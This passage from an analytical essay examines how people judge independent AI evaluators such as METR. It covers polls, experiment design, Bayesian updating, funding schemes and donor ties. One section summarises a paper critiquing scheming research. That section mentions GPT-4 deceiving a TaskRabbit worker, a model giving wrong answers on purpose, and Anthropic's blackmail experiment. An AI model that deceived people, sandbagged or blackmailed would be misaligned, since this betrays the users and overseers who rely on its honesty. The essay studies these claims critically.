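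Two polls from 2025 asked more directly about who should do the work. Gallup found that 72 per cent of Americans thought independent experts should run safety tests, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent each company (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Respondents could evidently choose more than one. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Multinational and public-private partnerships did best among the named options, even though most respondents thought American leadership in AI was important.

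These figures all describe support for a role rather than for a particular organisation. Someone who wants independent experts to test AI may feel differently after learning who the experts are and who funds them. National differences also matter, at least for government evaluators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia were the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical.

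*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an older survey of machine-learning researchers, measured their trust in various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave non-governmental scientific organisations 2.12, the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit founded by technology companies) 1.89, and technology companies 0.98. The American public gave all three about 1.3, though in answer to slightly different questions. The researchers distinguished between kinds of body far more than the public did, which is a reason not to use public polls as a substitute for asking developers. However, the survey is too old to show whether developers trust today's evaluators.

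### An experiment with source labels

A source-label experiment can show whether open-weight developers would mark down a report because CAISI's name is on it, while surveys can show only that they distrust CAISI. The experimenter gives developers the same two-page report on how well a model resists misuse, randomly assigning half of them a copy with CAISI's name and the other half a copy with a university laboratory's. Each reader rates the method from 1 to 7, then answers narrower questions, such as whether there were enough test prompts and whether they would change their own model because of the result.

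Before reading anything, each participant should also estimate how likely such a model is to be dangerous and how reliable each source is. Ideally, both labels would be true. If CAISI and the university have each reached the same finding, the experimenter can use either name without lying to people who know the field and might well spot a fake.

How many readers does this take? It depends on the size of the effect, which researchers usually give in standard deviations. If ratings on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is a little under half a point. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, so each group needs

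2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174.2

or about 175 people, and 350 altogether.

That only detects a label effect within one community. Usually the more interesting question is whether the label matters more to open-weight developers than to staff at closed labs. The experiment then has four cells, one for each combination of community and label, and estimates the difference between the two communities' label effects. This estimate carries the sampling error of four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a difference of 0.3 requires about 349 people per cell, or 1,396 altogether.

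Even that estimate is optimistic. If CAISI's name lowers acceptance by 0.3 standard deviations among open-weight developers and by 0.15 among closed-lab staff, the difference between the groups is only 0.15. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample, to nearly 5,600.

Few researchers could recruit so many AI developers. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers in early 2026, which would fill only one of the four cells. The experiment would need fewer participants if each person rated two comparable reports, one under each name, in random order. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 175 people from each community would be enough, or 350 in all. However, participants who see both names may guess the experiment's purpose.

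Verasight's June survey contains a small real example, though it concerns a bill instead of an evaluator. The bill would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. A random half of the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 per cent with Sanders's name and 69 per cent without it. With about 845 people in each half, the survey could reliably detect only a difference of 6 points or more, so the gap may be due to chance.

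But strong support and strong opposition were both 3 points higher when people saw the name. These differences are also small, but they are consistent with the name attracting one group and repelling another, in which case the overall average would hide most of its effect. An experiment on AI evaluators that pooled all the communities could miss an effect for the same reason.

### How careful readers can disagree about an evaluator

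A clear label effect still wouldn't prove that anyone was biased, because people may have good reasons to trust one source more than another. The laboratory studies of motivated reasoning had the same problem. Two unbiased readers can reach very different conclusions, as a numerical example shows.

Suppose an evaluator is either careful or slanted. A careful one reports danger with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't. A slanted one always reports danger. Reader A thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the model is dangerous and a 0.9 chance that the evaluator is careful. Reader B puts these chances at 0.1 and 0.3. Both treat the two questions as independent until the evaluator reports danger.

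This could have happened in four ways. The probability of each is the product of the reader's belief about the model, the reader's belief about the evaluator, and the chance that such an evaluator would report such a model as dangerous.

| How a report of danger could come about | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, careful evaluator | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.027 |
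| Safe model, careful evaluator | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027 |
| Dangerous model, slanted evaluator | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.050 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.070 |
| Safe model, slanted evaluator | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.050 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.630 |
| Total | 0.550 | 0.754 |

A reader's new belief that the model is dangerous is the sum of the two rows with a dangerous model, divided by the total. This is (0.405 + 0.050) ÷ 0.550 = 0.83 for A and (0.027 + 0.070) ÷ 0.754 = 0.13 for B. The same calculation with the two rows for a careful evaluator gives the new belief that the evaluator is careful, which is (0.405 + 0.045) ÷ 0.550 = 0.82 for A and (0.027 + 0.027) ÷ 0.754 = 0.07 for B.

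Both readers followed the rules of probability exactly. Yet A is now fairly sure that the model is dangerous, while B has barely changed their mind about the danger and has almost stopped trusting the evaluator. Their probabilities that the model is dangerous were 0.4 apart at the start and 0.7 apart at the end. Someone who saw only their reactions might well accuse B of discrediting the evaluator because B disliked the finding.

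A also lost a little trust in the evaluator, because a slanted evaluator is more likely than a careful one to report danger. This loss grows with each report of danger. If the evaluator reports danger in four unrelated models, and A still thinks half of all models are dangerous, A's confidence in the evaluator falls to 0.36. Open-weight developers who distrust an evaluator after its fourth report of danger could be reasoning this way.

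A report of no danger would have had the opposite effect. In this example a slanted evaluator never issues one, so both readers would become certain that the evaluator was careful. Real suspicions are less absolute. If B thinks that a slanted evaluator would clear one model in ten, B's trust after a clean report rises from 0.3 to 0.78. Either way, an evaluator can gain far more trust from a distrustful community by publishing a result that the community didn't expect than by publishing one it expected.

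B would also show bias if its belief in the danger fell after an alarming report, for example from 0.1 to 0.05. Both kinds of evaluator are at least as likely to report danger when it is real as when it is not, so B's stated beliefs cannot explain the fall. Another sign of bias would be if B said beforehand that a slanted evaluator never clears a model, saw the evaluator clear one, and still called it slanted.

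This is why the experimenter should ask people, before they read the report, what they believe and how often they would expect each kind of evaluator to raise an alarm. The experimenter can then calculate what each reader should believe after reading it. Most readers' actual beliefs will be noticeably different, because hardly anyone does this arithmetic in their head. But readers who are just bad at the arithmetic should make similar errors whether the news is welcome or not, while motivated readers' errors should favour the welcome conclusion in both cases.

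Narrow factual questions also help. A developer may reasonably trust a stranger's summary less than a friend's, but if the scoring code is shown, the publisher's name should not affect the developer's judgment of whether the code marks a correct answer wrong.

### METR's two findings

Nobody in a public argument states their probabilities beforehand. Some disputes offer a rough substitute, because the evaluator stays the same while its finding changes.

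METR's best-known work measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, which people could cite as a sign that AI would soon do serious work alone. METR (2025) says that the trend covered only software tasks that a computer could score, but that many readers took it to cover tasks of every kind. METR wished its blog post had made this clearer.

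That July it published a result that seemed to point the other way. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

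METR considered leading with the developers' misjudgement, which had stronger evidence, and playing down the slowdown. Many of its staff believed that AI was advancing quickly. It put the slowdown in the title of the main chart anyway, partly because the result was in some tension with its own earlier work. For a reader who suspected METR of exaggerating what AI can do, this was much like the clean report in the example and should have raised their trust in METR's other results.

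The trial that found developers were slower with AI got attention. The software blog Birchtree remembered it as "all over the place" in *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. No study seems to have followed the same people's reactions to both the slowdown and the time horizons, so it is only a suspicion that sceptics of AI welcomed the first finding and dismissed the second, while enthusiasts did the reverse.

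There is also an innocent explanation. Both findings can be true, because the trial measured how fast experts worked on large, familiar projects with high standards, while the time-horizon tests measured whether a model could finish a self-contained, scored task. Someone could also prefer the trial because it was randomised, or doubt it because it had only 16 developers and a confidence interval that ran from 2 to 39 per cent slower. Detecting selective reading would require checking whether people who wrote about both results mentioned the limitations of each, or only of the one they disliked.

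A later METR experiment, begun in August 2025, complicates things further. It involved 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so neither group's result rules out zero effect.

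METR called this very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment tended to miss the tasks where AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long anything took. METR judged that, by early 2026, AI was probably speeding developers up, and by more than the new estimates suggested. In May it tried a survey instead, which it described as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence (METR, 2026).

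Some people then overstated this result as well. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts announcing that METR had found an 18 per cent productivity boost. Others missed the update, including Birchtree, which picked it up only months later. People who cited the slowdown in 2025 and stopped in 2026 were therefore not necessarily being inconsistent, and neither were those who kept citing it because they hadn't seen the update.

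### Sacks and the paper on scheming

The same critic can react differently to different evaluators. David Sacks has criticised METR, but in July 2025 he praised a paper by the UK AI Security Institute. The paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". But when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs.

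Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the scheming research for its unclear theory of what would count as scheming and for exaggerating its results. For example, they point out that in the famous story of GPT-4 deceiving a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model.

In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and it did, which could simply mean that models follow instructions. The paper also suggests changing the story while keeping the structure. For example, a model that wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting down sounds menacing, but it would not if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend.

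Sacks's charge that the tests were designed to grab headlines goes beyond the paper's criticism. Summerfield and colleagues warn that safety researchers belong to a close community and may fall into motivated reasoning, but they also say that most of these researchers act out of genuine concern and that some of the research is good. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. Sacks repeated the criticism without these caveats, as readers who like a conclusion often do.

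The innocent explanation is stronger here than it may look. Sacks could agree with the institute without trusting it, because anyone can check who suggested TaskRabbit. His objection also seems settled. He made much the same complaint about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and he returned to that experiment in a 2026 television interview, covered in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He had some support from the experiment's lead author, Aengus Lynch, who told Transformer he had set out to make a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks.

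Sacks's response to a finding from the same institute that doesn't suit him could separate the two explanations. One candidate is the institute's report of 4 August 2026, which disclosed unauthorised access to the software platform GitHub during its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The security expert Bruce Schneier liked the lessons the institute drew from its mistakes, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GitHub is a real service, so the complaint that researchers had written a contrived story would be weaker. If Sacks rejected that report for a flaw he had overlooked in the 2025 paper, it would be fair to suspect that he accepts or rejects evaluators according to their results.

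The people whose work the paper criticised faced a similar test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained to Transformer that the paper grouped his work with the rest, although it had credited his study with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest, but he agreed that machine-learning researchers needed more training in designing experiments. That is a modest verbal concession. Acceptance would be better shown if later scheming studies had added the control conditions that the institute asked for.

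## Deciding who pays the evaluator

A critic who finds nothing wrong with an evaluator's methods may still ask who paid for the test. The money can come from the company whose model is being tested, from philanthropists, from a fund that many companies pay into, or from government. Each payer gains some influence over the evaluator. The last column of the table is inferred from what each community stands to lose.

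| Who pays | Who gains leverage | How it might show | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under test | The company, which can take its next contract elsewhere | Results just inside a safety limit, fees too low to cover the work, a new evaluator after a bad report | Competitors, safety campaigners, researchers on present harms |
| Philanthropists | Donors, who choose which risks to pay for and whether to renew | Many tests for the donors' main worries and few for anything else | Opponents of regulation, open-weight developers, researchers on present harms |
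| A pooled industry fund | The largest contributors, and whoever assigns the work | Milder findings about large contributors than about small ones | Small and open-weight developers, firms outside the fund |
| Government | The politicians who set the budget | Topics or findings that change with the administration, harsher treatment of foreign models | Foreign developers, opponents of regulation |

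METR relies on donations, and critics have objected to its donors. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. With that much money it can afford to refuse company fees. Donors rarely gain from a particular finding about a particular model, but they can decide which dangers evaluators look for. This influence is hard to spot in any one report, because every report could be accurate even if nobody funds tests for, say, discrimination. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that philanthropy is also unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

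A company can pay for an evaluator's time or for the test itself, as OpenAI did when it funded FrontierMath. The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own examiners comes from Indian factories.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples,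 so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, and towards the end the colleges repeated readings at a sample of those plants too.

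Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. They placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings.

The new system reduced false passes by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't simply come from better auditors signing up. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings. Average pollution from the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

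Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings. A reputation for leniency would still bring in business if plants chose their auditors. Auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, which may have made them more afraid of losing the work.

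There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI. The researchers raised the pool's money for the study, so the experiment did not test a pool funded by the audited companies. Pollution is also easier to recheck than some AI evaluations. A second team can rerun a fixed set of prompts on the same version of a model, but no instrument can check an evaluator's judgement that a model would not sabotage its developer.

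### Doctors and drug-company money

More truthful audits would have achieved little if nobody had believed them. Gujarat's regulator thought the old audits so inaccurate that its reviews of them were mostly a formality, and the plants probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to take the new ones seriously. An evaluator needs to report accurately, but it also needs readers who will act on its reports, and a payment scheme can make the reports accurate without persuading anyone to act on them.

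In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) studied how funding disclosures affect doctors' belief in trial results. They asked 269 American specialists in internal medicine to read short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. They varied how rigorous each trial was, for example by changing its size, its length and whether it was randomised. They also varied the funding statement, which named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), named one of the 12 largest drug companies, or was absent. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that each doctor read three summaries, together covering every level of rigour and every kind of funding statement.

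The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and had more confidence in the good ones. But at any given level of rigour, they rated a company-funded trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. NIH funding inspired the most confidence, according to NEJM Clinician. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports that this worried the researchers, who wrote that "methodologic rigor" should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility.

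The experiment probably exaggerates how much readers care about funding in ordinary life. The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding statements, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out. The company-funded version also disclosed the lead author's financial ties, so the doctors may have been reacting to those ties.

Two later experiments hid their purpose from participants and found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials. On a scale from 0 to 10, naming the funder raised confidence by 0.2 points (interval −0.6 to +1.0), and naming the authors' conflicts of interest as well lowered it by 0.4 (interval −1.3 to +0.4). In *The effects of industry funding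 and positive outcomes*, by Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), 395 Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic, and the funding statement changed its credibility by only about 0.1 points out of 10. When asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results, but they didn't seem to apply this to the summary they had read.

So people may discount paid-for research mainly when something makes them think about the payment. In a dispute over an AI evaluator, the evaluated company's rivals will have the payment very much in mind. They may also start out suspicious. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 55 per cent of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

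The suspicion can also be sensible. A reader can see a trial's size and design, but not the data its funder withheld or the other trials it never published. Oostrom (2024) cites Effexor, an antidepressant Wyeth introduced in 1993 to compete with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Every trial was randomised and double-blind and compared the same two drugs, so a doctor who judged them by their design would have seen nothing wrong. Three trials are very few, but the example makes it hard to agree with Kesselheim and colleagues that doctors should mostly ignore the funder. Publishing every planned test, including the failures, would give AI developers less reason to look at who paid.

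### Anthropic's payments and the pooled fund

Anthropic pays one of its outside evaluators directly. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would work inside the company, testing its safeguards and assessing whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would fund the work because it was urgent, and admitted that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. CNBC reported that Anthropic thought the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. METR and other nonprofits planned to test parts of the same arrangement with their own money.

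Letting companies pay their own evaluators has worked badly in finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fear that AI companies will shop around for evaluators in the same way. An evaluator may also earn other fees from the company it evaluates. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture is a consultancy too, so people will want to know what else it sells to Anthropic.

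None of this shows that Faculty will go easy on Anthropic. If METR does similar work at Anthropic with its own money, as it planned, comparing the two evaluators' reports may be a way to check. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that made this kind of comparison for companies rated by two credit agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. If Faculty and METR examined the same safeguard on the same model, a series of milder reports from Faculty would be some evidence that the payment mattered. Anthropic would have to let both publish enough detail for outsiders to compare their findings.

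Koivula and Tlaie want companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund instead. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to stop working on a company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

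The largest contributors might capture such a fund. Suppose that four companies spend $100 billion, $60 billion, $21 billion and $19 billion. In proportion to that spending, they would contribute $50 million, $30 million, $10.5 million and $9.5 million, so the largest would provide half of the fund's $100 million. If contributions are voluntary, that company could have influence without a seat on the board, because everyone who depends on the fund would know that it would lose half its money if the company left. Open-weight developers might also object to a fund that the Forum had set up, whatever its rules said.

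One response is to put the money where contributors cannot take it back. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove users' posts. It placed an initial $130 million in an irrevocable trust, and nobody can end a board member's contract early without the trustees' consent. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. They prefer a compulsory fee like the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. A company that refuses to pay that fee faces legal action. Large payers could still lobby the legislature to lower an AI fee, but they would have to do so in public and could not stop paying after an unfavorable report.

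### Licensing evaluators

Lawmakers have taken up licensing faster than any other approach. In June 2025 Fathom proposed independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government licenses to check whether AI companies meet defined safety goals. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

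California enacted two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate organisations as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they demonstrate their expertise, independence and methods. Organisations that want to act as IVOs must have the designation by 2028, but the law doesn't require AI companies to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them.

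The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department to assess large developers of the most advanced models every six months and verify that the developers are reducing catastrophic risks. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with drafting help from Fathom, and it was still a proposal in November. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has told one of the sponsors that the company supports the IVO provision. But the bill's prospects are doubtful because President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and seems content to let it continue.

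Among other states, Illinois passed the strongest requirement in July. Large developers there must have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five IVOs, Virginia has authorised a commission to study the idea, and Ohio is considering a voluntary licence. Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but criticise current plans for focusing on catastrophic risks and the largest developers. They want IVOs to also examine everyday uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Their affiliations include an Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have their own interest in how much evaluation the law funds.

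Licensing alone won't stop evaluators from competing to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors held government certificates that the regulator could revoke, but the plants chose and paid the auditors and rarely had to worry about anyone checking the readings. An AI company that can choose among several licensed IVOs could likewise look for a lenient one. Supporters can reply that a licensing agency would review the IVOs' work and withdraw licences for poor assessments. Gujarat's rules provided for much the same, so the value of this safeguard depends on whether the agency has the staff and access to repeat some of the tests.

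### Collecting and sharing out the money

Kalkar and colleagues propose to take the choice of evaluator away from the companies altogether. Their scheme would work roughly as follows.

1. A law makes AI companies pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale. The fee depends on how much evaluation a company's models will probably need, how often they change and how complex they are to assess.
2. A fund administrator collects the fees. It operates under the public body that designates IVOs but has separate governors, and neither AI companies nor IVOs have any part in running it. A publicly accountable body approves its budget, and independent auditors check its accounts every year.
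3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts. One pays for evaluations, and another is a reserve for repeat tests and incidents. The others cover grants for shared methods and new evaluators, public reports of combined findings, and administration.
4. IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan of the evaluation. The administrator rules out inadequate plans before comparing prices, while a committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest oversees the choice. If several IVOs qualify, the administrator uses rotation or a competition. The company may object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose another.
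5. The IVO receives its money in stages, for example after collecting the data, handing over the evidence and submitting the final assessment. Its pay does not depend on what it finds, and the administrator doesn't see the findings.

The scheme keeps the parts of the Gujarat experiment that separated the auditor from the plant, but its checks are weaker. Gujarat's auditors knew that a second team would repeat one in five of their readings, chosen at random. Here the reserve pays for a repeat test only when documented risks or evidence call for one, so an IVO might often guess that nobody would check its work. The stages reward an IVO for following its plan but not for accuracy, although the designating body's quality reviews would affect who gets later jobs. Adding random repeats would be sensible for any test that a second team can rerun. Under the reserve, companies and the original evaluators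 already cannot veto repeat work.

Building all this would take time, since many of the bodies it requires, including the fund administrator, don't exist yet.

### Political control and company support

A fund that is independent of AI companies can still depend on politicians. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that annoyed the administration might fear for its licence even if AI companies had paid for all of its work. With direct government funding, a legislature could also cut its budget. Compulsory fees, fixed terms and published rules for assigning work would reduce this danger, but somebody would still have to appoint the people who apply the rules. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts among the problems that still need research.

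Mixed funding may help when the funders want different things. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps its research and review committees independent of both. Each funder has a reason to watch for favours to the other. An AI evaluator might similarly combine company fees with public money, but this would do little to reassure a Chinese developer whose models were being tested with money from American companies and the American government.

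The large laboratories' support for IVOs may make people suspicious. A small developer could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI and Anthropic like the idea because they can afford the assessments and others can't, or because they expect friendly assessors. A more generous explanation is that a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to want one predictable set of rules. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement but that California could set the rules in the meantime.

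The companies have given up very little by offering their support so far. SB 813 requires nothing of them, and OpenAI's endorsement came too late to affect whether the California bills passed. Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government money is more interesting, because a pool like the one Kalkar and colleagues describe would take away its power to choose and pay Faculty. A bill with compulsory fees and assigned evaluators would show whether either company supports independent evaluation when it has to give up that power.

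## Checking the evaluator's staff and donors

METR was already refusing company fees when Dario Amodei recommended it to the rest of the industry in September 2026, but critics still attacked its independence, pointing to its founders, its donors and its staff's former employers. Most of the basic facts are public, and the dispute is mainly about which ties could change what METR reports.

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, led ARC, which hired Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, to run the team. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that the team separated from ARC in 2023, that Barnes is still its chief executive, and that her staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR has continued to hire from these companies, and its *November 2025 progress report*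 (2025) lists a new senior economist whose previous job was at OpenAI.

Donors provide most of METR's money, including about $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026. The donors it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. They also include funders close to effective altruism, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on any of them. The UK AI Security Institute is also a donor, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

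METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does accept free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Conservative critics object to METR's values as well as its connections. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), drawing on the New York Post, points out that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei, that Barnes was close to effective altruism as a student, and that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford, which the article describes as an alleged hub of the movement. The article says effective altruists put the "global good" above individual people and communities.

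The article doesn't identify any METR finding that these ties distorted, but the complaint about values doesn't depend on one. Somebody at METR has to decide which dangers deserve months of work and how much evidence justifies a warning. People who worry mainly about human survival may decide differently from people who worry mainly about jobs in their own town. The article also omits METR's best-documented foreign connections, its income from the British institute and the European AI Office.

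David Sacks questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape. Anthropic's competitors have the most to fear from such links. If every leading company admits METR on Amodei's recommendation, OpenAI and xAI will open their records to people who may have friends at Anthropic and donors who profit from its success.

Sacks was not a neutral observer of Anthropic. Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture" (bending regulation to a company's own advantage). He would probably have disliked any evaluator that Anthropic chose, which is a reason to check his claims, though they may still be true.

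One such investor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who invested early in Anthropic and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund has reportedly given METR at most $752,000 since METR's founding. That is about 1 per cent of the $71 million in pledges, but the grants cover several years and the pledges only six months, so the percentage doesn't measure Tallinn's share of METR's funding. If the fund had given all $752,000 in 2024, it would have supplied about 5.5 per cent of that year's $13.6 million in contributions. Its share may have been larger when METR was new, but it is hard to see why METR would soften a report in 2026 to keep a donor of this size.

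### The claim about Moskovitz's shares

In a post that drew nearly 5 million views, Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help pay for METR. He wanted Congress to investigate. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked it.

Bass can be right only if Moskovitz's charitable money includes Anthropic shares, which it does. Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. Moskovitz says that a foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit.

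Money from the shares must also reach Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the two charitable organisations that Bass says support METR. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says the shares did not go to either organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private investments together, so it doesn't show whether the shares are among them.

Finally, one of these organisations must fund METR. METR's donor list names neither, though it ends with "many others". But Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, seems to have recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022, when METR was still part of ARC. Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and Dario's sister.

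If all of this were true, the donor's incentive would be large. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so a 0.8 per cent stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. A report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would cost the foundation about $77 million, more than METR's donors pledged in six months. But nobody has shown that money from these shares reaches METR, or that a donor has ever asked METR for a more favourable report.

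### A shared network

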